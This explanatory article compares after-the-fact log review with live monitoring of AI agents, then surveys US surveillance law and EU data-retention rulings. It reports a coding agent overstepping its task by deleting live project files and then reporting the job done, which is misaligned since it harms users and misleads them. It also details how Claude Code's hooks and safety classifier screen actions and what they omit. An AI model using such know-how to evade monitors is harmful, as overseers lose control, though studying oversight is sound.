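# After-the-Fact Log Review and Live Monitoring in the Oversight of AI Agents and Their Users

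## What after-the-fact review and live monitoring are

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as searching files, running commands, sending messages and making purchases. Anyone responsible for agents or their users can check on them in two ways. Retrospective audit means reviewing stored records after the activity is over, whether by software, people or both. Live monitoring means checking activity while it happens, early enough to alert someone or stop it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed both for AI agents, calling them "activity logs" and "real-time monitoring", and treated them as complements.

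### One session from start to finish

Suppose a developer on a Windows machine asks a coding agent to repair some failing tests and rebuild the test environment. The agent makes forty tool calls. Each tool call is a single request from the model to an outside program, such as to read a file or run a command. The first eighteen calls read and search files. Call 12 lists the contents of the test folder, and the listing marks one entry as a link to the live project. Calls 19 to 27 edit source files, and calls 28 to 30 run the tests. Call 31 deletes the test folder so that the agent can rebuild it, but the deletion follows the link and also deletes part of the live project. Nine more calls build the new folder and rerun the tests, and the agent reports that the job is done. The whole sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory.

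A live check would run just before call 31. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, supports such checks. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, users can attach a small program, called a hook, that runs before a tool call, receives the proposed command and can refuse it. The example given is a script that looks for `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything inside it. If the script finds those characters, Claude Code blocks the call and passes the reason to the model; otherwise, the call goes on to the ordinary permission rules. Other hooks run after a call has succeeded or when the session closes, so they can't prevent the deletion but can record it. In its developer kit documentation, Anthropic suggests blocking dangerous commands before they run and writing file changes to an audit trail afterwards.

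A later review would happen some time after call 40, perhaps an hour or perhaps a year. The reviewer can compare call 12 with call 31 in the log, the stored record of the session, and work out what went wrong, but the files are still gone.

A similar incident allegedly happened in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote in a since-deleted Reddit post that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment, mistook links for real folders and followed them into the working files. It also wrecked the project's Git repository, which holds the earlier versions of each file. All of this rests on one person's post. If the figures are right and the agent deleted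 files at an even pace, about 28,000 were gone within the first minute, before an alarm set off at that point could have helped save them.

An early check has less information to work with, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. It would examine thirteen of the forty calls above. File reads and searches skip it because they change nothing, and edits inside the project skip it because the developer can review them later in version control. Anthropic therefore leaves reversible actions to after-the-fact review even when a live check is running. At call 31, the classifier would receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so it would lack the folder listing from call 12 that showed the link, the one fact that explains the accident. Anthropic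 removes tool results because they may carry hostile instructions planted by an outsider, and removes the agent's own prose because it might sway the classifier's decision. The classifier could well block call 31 anyway, because nobody had clearly asked for an irreversible deletion.

### Four acts under one name

The word "monitoring" covers all of this and more. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a security guide, uses a software vendor's definition, "systematically tracking and analyzing an agent's behavior, outputs, and impact". That definition covers at least four separate acts. Someone collects the material by copying it into a store, software scans it, a person reads it, and a person or program acts on the result by blocking a command, closing an account, calling the police or rewriting a rule.

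A provider can collect, scan or read records without doing all three, and much of the argument about privacy depends on which of them it does. Chan and colleagues point out that a messaging service can filter out harmful messages immediately without keeping chat logs for later analysis. They noted that some cloud companies already sold language models to business customers on those terms, scanning for abuse as it happened and keeping no logs. Such terms are now called zero data retention, under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. However, the "no-logging" provision that Google offered when they wrote still kept logs for 72 hours. A company can also collect logs without reading them, and may hold a year of sessions that no employee ever opens.

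Having a person read an agent's actions may be the weakest form of live oversight, though it is the one most people picture. Before its classifier took over, Claude Code asked the user to approve each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The exact gap between testers and classifier deserves some suspicion, because Anthropic has a product to sell and testers with no code of their own at stake may click faster than a worried owner would. Those concerns don't explain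 the decline within a session as easily. The stream of small interruptions is probably the cause, since the users who approve 97% of requests for single steps reject 39% of the plans Claude submits to them.

### From blocking to the yearly audit

Each of the four acts can be immediate or delayed, and the delays can differ. Software can scan a message within a second, for example, while a person may not read the alert until days later. "Live" and "retrospective" are therefore two ends of a range, shown here for the example session.

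| When the check comes | What happens in the session | What the overseer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before execution | Software or a person refuses call 31 | Prevent the deletion |
| Within seconds | An alert goes out while files are disappearing | Halt the command and save the rest |
| Within minutes | A reviewer looks at the flagged session around call 40 | Stop the agent, restore from backup while the developer is still at work |
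| Daily, or by sample | A reviewer goes through yesterday's deletions, or one session in a hundred | Restore from backup, warn others, tighten the rules |
| Yearly | An auditor counts deletions across all teams | Find patterns, assign responsibility, change the system |

Only a check of the kind in the top row is interception, meaning live monitoring that can block, pause or change an action before it takes effect. (Lawyers use the word for something else, acquiring the contents of a communication in transit, whether or not anyone stops it.)

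A person can take part in interception if the agent waits for a decision. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. It sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones, about 90% of the total, and forwarded sensitive ones to a colleague over the office chat.

Some checks are both retrospective and live. An agent may hand part of its job to a second agent, called a subagent. When the subagent finishes, the classifier in Claude Code reviews everything the subagent did before its results go back to the main agent. Anthropic wants to catch subagents that hostile text has hijacked during their work. The review is a retrospective audit of the subagent, but it is live for the session as a whole because the main agent has not yet used the results.

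How early a check has to come depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes deleting data, sending messages and starting payments as irreversible, and work in a sealed test environment as reversible. It also considers the stakes and how much freedom the agent has by design. Deleting live files calls for a check in one of the top two rows.

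Some harms are visible only across many decisions. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens applicants, interviews them and makes hiring decisions for a company over a long period. If the agent is biased, each decision may look reasonable on its own, and the bias may appear only when someone compares many decisions across many firms. A live monitor has to judge each action as it happens, so it can catch only harms that are recognisable at that point. Chan and colleagues think live monitoring is best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, a cap on usage or a bar on leaking sensitive data.

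### What a log contains and who holds it

A log can hold the user's prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results and, where the system keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Chan and colleagues describe a range from brief summaries, or samples of them, to a full record of everything the agent did, and observe that fuller logs are more useful but also more expensive and more intrusive. In the example session, a full log would contain the text of every file the agent opened in its first eighteen calls. If one of those files was a customer list, the log would hold personal data about customers who never used the agent and may not know it exists.

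*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that an AI agent, unlike a human employee, can automatically produce a detailed record of its own activity, although its speed and scale make the usual ways of supervising people ineffective. But Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current software frameworks for agents do not consistently generate the records businesses need for monitoring.

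No single party holds all the records. The provider, the company that runs the model, may store the prompts and replies. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, may keep its own copy along with its business records. Part of the log may exist only on the user's device. The operator of an outside tool, such as a booking site, has only the requests that reached it. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients, where recording every step would cost too much to be practical and the data would still be scattered among companies that do not share it. People who download a model and run it on their own hardware may leave no log with any company.

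An agent could also damage a log. Anthropic says the default rules of Claude Code's classifier forbid the agent from disabling logging. A live check thus protects the log that later review depends on.

### Terms for comparing monitors

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Raising recall tends to raise the false positive rate too, as Anthropic's figures for its classifier show. A fast first stage, told to block when in doubt, caught about 93% of a set of dangerous actions but also stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage then rechecked the flagged actions, which cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but lowered recall to 83%.

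The 83% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real actions, so each one counts for almost two percentage points. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Recall was higher on a different test, in which the same classifier caught about 94% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out.

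Detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful activity and the moment the overseer can act on it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that, in March 2026, exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

The retention period is how long a record is kept before deletion, and the query window is the span of time that one search covers. A company might keep sessions for a year and let its investigators search one afternoon at a time, or keep them for thirty days and let anyone search all of them at once. A short retention period rules out some audits. Chan and colleagues warn that tracing slow harms may require keeping logs long after the agent that produced them is gone.

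### Who is overseen, and by whom

Oversight targets both agents that err or disobey and users who misuse a model, for instance to write malware or run a fraud. The same log can be used for both, but the user's messages play a different role in each. Claude Code's classifier judges an agent's action by whether the user's messages authorised it. When an overseer suspects the user, those messages are the evidence. A developer who tells the agent to destroy files before an inspection has clearly authorised the deletion, so a check designed to catch disobedient agents may let it through. The victim of an agent's mistake will also usually complain and hand over the log, while someone misusing a model will do neither. Some cases are mixed, such as when an outsider plants instructions on a web page that turn the agent against its user.

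The overseer may be the provider, an employer or the state. A provider can compare sessions across all its customers. An employer has authority over its own staff and their tools, and Anthropic's documentation says that administrators can install hooks in Claude Code that individual employees cannot switch off. The state can demand records from the other two and impose penalties. Chan and colleagues cite the US futures market regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain volume, as a model for high-risk agents. They also warn that once agents do much of what people once did themselves, information about an agent comes close to being information about its user, and that companies or governments could exploit this for unjustified surveillance.

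Retrospective audit and live monitoring can be compared on how much harm each catches, how much each intrudes on privacy and how each is abused. The privacy effects include aggregation, where combining records reveals much more than each does alone, and the chilling effect, where people give up lawful speech, reading or enquiry because they may be watched or recorded. Much of the longest experience with these questions comes from surveillance law, because courts have had to compare stored records with live listening since long before AI agents existed.

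## American surveillance law on live interception, stored records and time windows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. The police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a "search", and a judge may grant one only if they show probable cause and describe what they are looking for. Congress has also passed statutes that set stricter conditions for listening to a conversation live than for obtaining a stored copy.

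### The Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act

The strict conditions go back to *Berger v. New York*, a 1967 case about a hidden microphone. A microphone picks up everything anyone in the room says, and the defendant argued that no warrant could be specific enough to allow one. The Supreme Court disagreed but demanded limits. The Stanford law professor Orin Kerr (2026) recounts in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* that officers had to stop once they had the information they came for, and that every renewal required fresh probable cause. Congress put similar limits into the Wiretap Act in 1968.

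The Wiretap Act governs interception, which legally includes merely listening in. To get an order, officers must show necessity, meaning that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. They must also limit how much unrelated conversation they capture, a requirement called minimisation.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers messages and records that a service provider already holds. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) cites a Senate report from the time, which warned that data under a third party's control might have no constitutional protection. Congress responded with graded requirements, under which a subpoena is enough for a subscriber's name and payment details, but the contents of recent messages require a warrant.

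| | Wiretap Act order | Warrant for stored contents |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Officers must explain why ordinary methods won't do | No such condition |
| Minimisation | Officers must limit the capture of unrelated conversations | None in the Act, though the warrant must describe what officers seek |
| Time limit | 30 days at most, and each extension needs a new application | No limit in the Act on how far back the messages go |
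| Notice | The people named in the order normally learn of it within 90 days of its end | The government need not tell the user |

The 1986 scale also gave older messages less protection than new ones. Once a provider had stored an email for more than 180 days, the government could demand it without a warrant if it notified the user. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, an article for defence lawyers, cite *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held it unconstitutional for the government to access the contents of email without a warrant. Prosecutors now generally get warrants, but the 180-day rule is still in the statute. The rule made some sense when storage was expensive and old mail on a server looked abandoned. Today people keep years of messages on purpose, and a longer record reveals more about them.

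The wider gap between the two statutes is better justified. A wiretap order covers conversations that haven't happened yet, so officers can't say in advance what they will hear or who will be on the line. A stored message already exists, so a warrant for it can name the account and the dates.

That argument weakens as archives grow. Suppose investigators suspect someone of running a fraud through an AI agent, and the provider keeps its logs for three years. The investigators would need at least 37 consecutive orders, each with its own application, to follow the sessions live for three years, but they might need only one warrant to read the last three years of logs. A careful judge would limit the dates, but the Stored Communications Act does not require it. Like a telephone line, the archive would also contain plenty of unrelated material about other people. The uncertainty of live listening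 can justify a necessity test for wiretaps, but it is hard to see how it justifies having no minimisation rule for archives.

By attaching its heaviest conditions to live interception, Congress also restricted the method with the best chance of stopping a crime in progress. Investigators can use old messages to help solve a fraud, but to interrupt it, someone has to follow the sessions as they happen.

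### From eighteen minutes to two hours

The statutes do not specify how much surveillance counts as a search under the Constitution. Four rulings bear on this question, most recently the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The periods involved in these cases range from minutes to weeks.

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents attached a recording device to the outside of a phone booth that Charles Katz used for illegal betting. They recorded only while he was in the booth, making six recordings that averaged about three minutes each. The Court held that this was a search even though nobody had physically entered the booth. The decision led to the test that courts still use, which is whether the government has intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy".

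In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and followed it for 28 days. The majority decided the case on the narrow ground that attaching the device was a physical trespass. But five justices, in separate opinions, thought that tracking someone for that long invaded his privacy even without a trespass. One of them, Justice Samuel Alito, suggested that tracking a car on public roads for a shorter period would have been acceptable.

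Police in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) used stored records instead. While investigating a string of robberies, they ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location data, which it had collected for its own purposes. A second company supplied 127 days. The police had a court order under the Stored Communications Act, which requires less evidence than a warrant. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of such data was a search, and left open whether obtaining a shorter period would be.

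*Chatrie* dealt with a shorter period. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police learned little from witnesses and cameras except that he had come from the corner of a church and seemed to be talking on a phone. Twenty-five days later, still without a suspect, they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones inside a given area at a given time. The warrant went to Google. More than 500 million people had switched on its Location History feature, which logged their positions about every two minutes.

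Google first gave police an hour of anonymous data on the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Police narrowed these to nine, and Google sent two hours of each user's movements, both inside and outside the 150-metre radius. Police then asked for the names of three of the nine. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area immediately afterwards.

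Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the Court's opinion, which four others joined, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property.

### Why a short query window did not save the search

Kagan distinguished stored data from a tracker like the one in *Jones*. Police have to choose whom to follow before they attach a tracker, and they learn nothing about the days before. With Location History, they could choose the place, the time and the people after the crime, because Google had already recorded its users' locations. The U.S. Supreme Court had made the same point about suspects in *Carpenter*. In *Chatrie*, Kagan extended it to places, reasoning that a crime scene, a protest march or a private home had in effect been under surveillance all along.

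The government replied that two hours of data reveals little about anyone's life. Kagan answered that a single trip can be revealing, such as one to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. Some of the nine users' data showed visits to private homes, a school and a hospital. She also denied that searches had ever had a grace period, writing that a wiretap is a search however briefly it runs and citing the 18 minutes in *Katz*.

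Her other answer, which matters most for log review, was that even if the government took only a short extract, it chose that extract from a database covering all of a user's movements. She called the ability to pick the right two hours with hindsight "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit" on its power. An officer who can go directly to the relevant hour spends almost none of the time and money needed to watch someone for a month to learn one fact, and can search anyone else's records in the database just as easily.

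The same reasoning applies to a company that keeps a year of agent sessions but searches them one afternoon at a time, since the retention period determines what is available to search. A short query window still limits what is disclosed. In the credit union case, it kept police from receiving data on most of Google's users or on Chatrie's other movements. Under *Chatrie*, a short window doesn't remove the need for a warrant, but it still counts when a judge decides whether the warrant is specific enough.

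Kerr disputes how much the size of a database should matter. Chatrie's lawyers argued that Google had to search all 500 million users to find the 19. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reports that they compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank. Kerr answers that a computer scan reveals nothing about the people it passes over, except that their phones were somewhere else. He compares it to a drug-sniffing dog that walks past a bag without reacting. In his view, the search consists of what the filter exposes to people, and the amount of data it scans is a detail of network design.

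If Kerr is right, software that scans every session in a log and shows a person only the few that match intrudes mainly on those few. His argument is strongest for a narrow filter such as "within 150 metres between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m.". It is weaker for a model asked to flag anything suspicious, because the model assesses every session and even the absence of a flag may reveal something about the user. The Court did not decide whether the scan itself was lawful.

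### The dissent and the open questions

Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose their constitutional claim to privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Alito argued that Google was like the bank because Chatrie had chosen to switch on Location History, about two-thirds of active account holders did not use it, and Google used the data for its own advertising business. He also stressed that two hours of location data around a public building is far less than the long record in *Carpenter*.

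The majority doubted that the choice was very free. Google prompted users repeatedly and told people with Android phones that their devices might not "work correctly" without the feature, but the prompt did not explain how often the feature would record them. Kagan also wrote that nearly everything people do on a phone involves opting in to something, and that they should not lose their rights by using phones in the ordinary way.

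Alito asked the majority why phone location should be protected when bank records are not. Card payments can also reveal a person's doctor, church and politics, and living without a card is difficult. Just Security welcomed the ruling but agrees that the Court never fully explained the difference. *Chatrie* leaves *Miller* in place, so lower courts have to decide whether each kind of data is more like phone location or bank records.

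The Court also sent two questions back to the appeals court: whether this warrant was valid, and whether prosecutors may use the evidence anyway because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have found the later stages unlawful because no judge reviewed the choice of nine users or of three. She noted that police first asked for the fuller data on all 19 and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The practical check on the government at that stage therefore came from the company holding the records. Police can still act without a warrant in an emergency, and Just Security adds that the ruling does not prevent the government from buying similar data from brokers.

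In July 2025, before the decision, Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This protected users more completely than the ruling did, because a company can't hand over data it doesn't hold. Other companies still collect location data. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations with no stated limit on how long the company may keep them.

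It is unclear how much the move hindered police in solving crimes. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, which suggests that police found them useful. But the number of searches of an archive is a poor guide to how many crimes they solve, and Kerr found surprisingly few prosecutions that relied on a geofence warrant. He quotes Richard Salgado, who helped write Google's policy on the warrants, as calling them little more than "investigative lottery tickets" and saying that police abandoned many before asking for a name. This is one insider's recollection, and Kerr urges caution because it was not part of the court record.

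### The mosaic theory

The mosaic theory underlies the argument about hours and days. It holds that many pieces of surveillance, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search. A passer-by might see someone enter a clinic, a church or a bar, but nobody would normally put together a month of such sightings. A federal appeals court adopted this reasoning in the case that became *Jones*, and the five justices who objected to 28 days of tracking came close to adopting it.

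Kerr objects that courts can't apply the theory consistently, because nobody knows how many records police can collect before it counts as a search. If a week of records is a search, he writes, police could ask for six days and 23 hours, then do it again. More fundamentally, he argues, the importance of a new fact depends on what the investigator already knows, so an address that is useless to one officer may be the last detail another needs.

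Kerr supported the government's side in *Chatrie*, but he advised the Court to reject its argument that two hours was too short to count. The Court rejected that argument, partly for the reason Kerr gave. Kagan asked whether an officer under a six-hour limit could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. She disagreed with Kerr, however, about whether a search had occurred.

Baltimore is the clearest example of the theory applied to bulk recording. In 2020 a contractor for the city's police flew planes that photographed most of Baltimore for about 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots. After a crime, analysts used the pictures to trace dots backwards and forwards from the scene. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the appeals court held that using this data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. No single image of a dot on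 a public street would have been a search, but the court relied, as the Congressional Research Service notes, on the volume and detail of the data. The city argued that the planes did not fly at night, so each track broke off after a few hours. The judges thought police could fill the gaps by combining the tracks with other information, such as where a dot started and ended its day.

The recording in Baltimore, much like a provider's logging, covered everyone before anyone was suspected. The case also shows why removing names from a log may protect people less than it seems to, since a regular pattern of activity can identify the person behind it.

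Lawyers disagree about whether *Chatrie* has made the mosaic theory unnecessary. The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may end the theory in practice. If collecting two hours of phone location data is already a search, courts no longer have to count days. That seems right for phone location, but individual pieces of other kinds of data are unprotected, and courts still need a way to decide when collecting them becomes a search. Number plates, for example, are in plain view, and federal courts have generally rejected challenges to the cameras that read them. *D.C.Cir.: Pole camera not governed by mosaic theory*, a legal blog post, reports a 2025 decision that allowed police to film a resident from a pole. Fairbanks's *Masterpiece or Mess* sorts lower-court rulings on phone records, GPS trackers, plate readers and pole cameras by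 whether they applied the theory or refused to.

*Chatrie* may also depend on the mosaic theory more than it appears to. Kagan treated a two-hour extract as serious largely because the government could reach everything else in the database. She looked for aggregation in what the company had stored, whereas earlier judges had looked for it in what the police had taken. An earlier law review note, *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, identified a similar shift in *Carpenter*, where the Court focused on the nature of the information. Some scholars quoted in The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* expect the new ruling to affect plate readers, whose operators also build large searchable databases.

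### Chat logs and agent logs

Courts have not settled whether any of this protects conversations with an AI system. In May 2026, shortly before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service found that no federal court appeared to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. Police already obtain these histories, usually with warrants, so courts have had few chances to decide the question.

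The case for protecting chats starts with how much they reveal. Panellists at a discussion written up by the law firm Perkins Coie argued that chatbot conversations are comprehensive and sensitive enough for *Carpenter* to cover them, and the digital rights group EFF compares a single thread to a diary. Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* adds support for this argument. She described Location History as a personal journal and likened it to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. Suarez and Mieczkowski think that description fits a chat log even better, but they warn that *Chatrie* is a ruling about location. For the contents of a prompt, they would rely first on the *Warshak* decision about email.

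The comparison with email has a weak point. An email provider carries a message to somebody else, whereas a chatbot's provider runs the system that reads and answers it, so a prosecutor can argue that the user was writing to the company. Courts disagree about search engines, which are in a similar position. Fallon, a lawyer writing on a data privacy blog, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Colorado's highest court found that people do have a privacy interest in their search history, but under the state's constitution.

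*United States v. Heppner* has become the best-known ruling on AI chats, but it concerns legal privilege rather than surveillance law. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defence. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home under a warrant whose validity he did not challenge. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that it did not, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also held that the separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply.

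Rakoff also said that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. This reasoning is close to the third-party doctrine, and prosecutors may well quote it in arguments about searches. Lawfare criticises Rakoff for deciding more than he needed to, since the absence of a lawyer had already settled the matter. The ruling also came four months before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court gave little weight to terms that users accept in order to use a service. *Heppner* does not hold that police can take chat logs from a provider without a warrant, since nobody asked Rakoff to decide that question.

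The Stored Communications Act may cover AI chat logs regardless of what the Constitution requires. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that both prompts and replies are "contents" under the Act and that AI companies are among the providers the Act regulates. It also points to signs that the government took the same view in its application for a warrant to OpenAI. If this reading is correct, police can't get the text of recent chats with only a subpoena, even if the third-party doctrine applies.

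The argument for protection is weaker for agent logs. A developer may think of a conversation as her own journal, but she has probably never looked at most of the tool calls her agent made. If her employer deployed the agent, the log looks much like an ordinary business record. The agent itself has no rights to assert. Where the log includes a list of customers, as in the coding session described earlier, the customers have the weakest position. They gave their details to a business, so the government can invoke the third-party doctrine against them, and the developer can't object on their behalf because defendants may assert only their own Fourth Amendment rights. An agent that opens thousands of files can therefore put many people's information into a searchable record without any of them having a clear way to contest the search.

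### What binds companies

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a company that reviews its own logs for its own reasons does not violate it. If officials enlist the company to search on their behalf, courts treat it as an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment then applies. American constitutional law barely addresses how long a business keeps records, whereas European courts have ruled on retention.

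The wiretap statutes apply to companies. Someone whose conversation a company unlawfully intercepts can sue, and federal law allows damages of $10,000 or more without proof of financial loss. But the exceptions are broad. Under federal law, the consent of one party to a conversation is normally enough, and a party can record what it receives. A communications provider may also intercept messages when necessary to run its service or protect its rights and property. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential call.

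These exceptions probably cover most live checks by a provider monitoring its own chatbot, because the company receives the prompts directly and has usually obtained consent through its terms. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI argues that the plaintiff consented by accepting terms that said her prompts might go to third parties. In another proposed class action, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside companies' staff reviewed millions of conversations. Both cases will test how much a general privacy policy permits, and the second raises the question of whether people who accept automated processing have also agreed to human readers.

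Vendors that listen to other people's conversations face more legal risk. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued over a Google product that transcribes calls live and suggests replies to the human agent. Google said it only supplied a tool to those companies, which were parties to the calls. In 2025 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead under state law because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models. They did not have to show that it had done so. Another California judge let a similar suit proceed that year against ConverseNow, whose AI takes phone orders for restaurants. These early rulings decided only whether the suits could continue, and other judges have treated vendors as extensions of their clients. A company that hires an outside firm to monitor calls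 or chats live would be safer if the contract and the technical design prevented the firm from using the contents for anything else.

Reading the same conversation later carries less risk under these statutes. Federal courts have generally held that an interception must take place while the message is in transit, so opening a stored copy falls outside the Wiretap Act. The Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to stored messages but exempts the provider of the service. It also bars the provider from voluntarily disclosing the contents to outsiders, with exceptions that include consent and life-threatening emergencies. A cautious legal department thus has some reason to prefer logging conversations and reviewing them later, particularly when they include people who never accepted the company's terms. Any investigator with a warrant can then obtain the logs.

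## European law on data retention and real-time analysis

European courts require governments to justify storing personal records, even if nobody has read them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled repeatedly on laws that make companies keep their customers' data. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on intelligence agencies that collect communications in bulk. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom.

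### The proportionality test

Both courts first ask whether a measure interferes with private life. If it does, they ask whether the interference is proportionate, a question lawyers usually break into four steps. The measure must have a legitimate aim, such as fighting crime. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps at least somewhat to achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work as well. Finally, its benefit must outweigh the harm to the people affected. Judges often combine the last two steps.

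A law might require every AI company to keep all its users' conversations for two years so that police can investigate fraud. Its aim would be legitimate, and some of the conversations would help convict fraudsters. But the law would probably fail the necessity test, because police could instead ask companies to preserve the records of people they already suspect.

An American court first asks, as in *Chatrie*, whether the police conducted a search. If they did not, they need no justification under the Fourth Amendment. A European court would find an interference either way, then ask whose data the government obtained, for how long, for what purpose and under whose supervision. It can therefore accept a surveillance law in principle and still demand a shorter retention period or an outside reviewer. This flexibility leaves governments with less certainty, since they may not learn how much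 supervision is enough until a court has weighed the whole scheme.

### Laws that made companies keep everyone's records

The EU once required mass data retention. A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to keep customers' names and addresses, the numbers they dialled and their IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. According to *EU Data Retention Directive*, companies had to keep the data for between six months and two years, and the only permitted purpose was dealing with serious crime.

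In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union invalidated the Data Retention Directive. The court accepted the aim of fighting serious crime, but found that the directive interfered with the privacy of practically everyone without being limited to what was strictly necessary.

The day after the judgment, the Swedish telecoms firm Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop retaining the data and erase what it had. Swedish law still required companies to keep all traffic data (who contacted whom, when and how) and all location data for every subscriber. The EU Court of Justice heard the dispute together with a challenge to a British law that let a minister order companies to keep such data for up to 12 months.

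The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016), a press release on the *Tele2 Sverige* ruling, explains why both laws went too far. Taken as a whole, the records allowed "very precise conclusions" about people's private lives, and customers who didn't know what companies were keeping might feel under constant surveillance. The court allowed governments to order targeted retention to fight serious crime if objective evidence linked the chosen people or places to it.

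The Court also required a court or independent body to approve access to the stored data beforehand, except in urgent cases. Police can generally see only the data of people they suspect of involvement in serious crime, and they must notify those people. Companies must destroy the data irreversibly when the retention period ends. Under this approach, storing a record and opening it are separate interferences, and each needs its own justification.

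None of these laws covered the contents of messages. A log of AI conversations would hold contents as well as times and names, so a law that forced providers to keep everyone's logs would be harder to defend than the ones the Court rejected.

### How the 2020 ruling treated stored and live data

Several governments complained that *Tele2 Sverige* had taken away a tool they needed for national security. The Court of Justice responded in October 2020 in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case named after a French digital rights group, by ruling on four measures directly relevant to the choice between stored records and live monitoring. The table is based on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020).

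| Measure | Whose traffic and location data | When a government may order it | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General retention | Everyone's | During a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable; for a limited but renewable period | A court or independent body with binding powers |
| Automated analysis | Everyone's | In the same circumstances | As for general retention |
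| Targeted retention | People or areas chosen on objective, non-discriminatory grounds | To fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security; for a limited period | A court or independent authority |
| Real-time collection | People whom officials have a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism | Only as far as strictly necessary | A court or independent body with binding powers, beforehand; promptly in urgent cases |

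The Court is stricter about targeted live collection than about targeted retention. A government can order companies to keep records from a high-crime district, even though most residents are innocent, but it can track someone in real time only if it suspects that person of a link to terrorism. The stricter rule is reasonable for location data, because officers who receive it live can find the person as well as learn where they have been.

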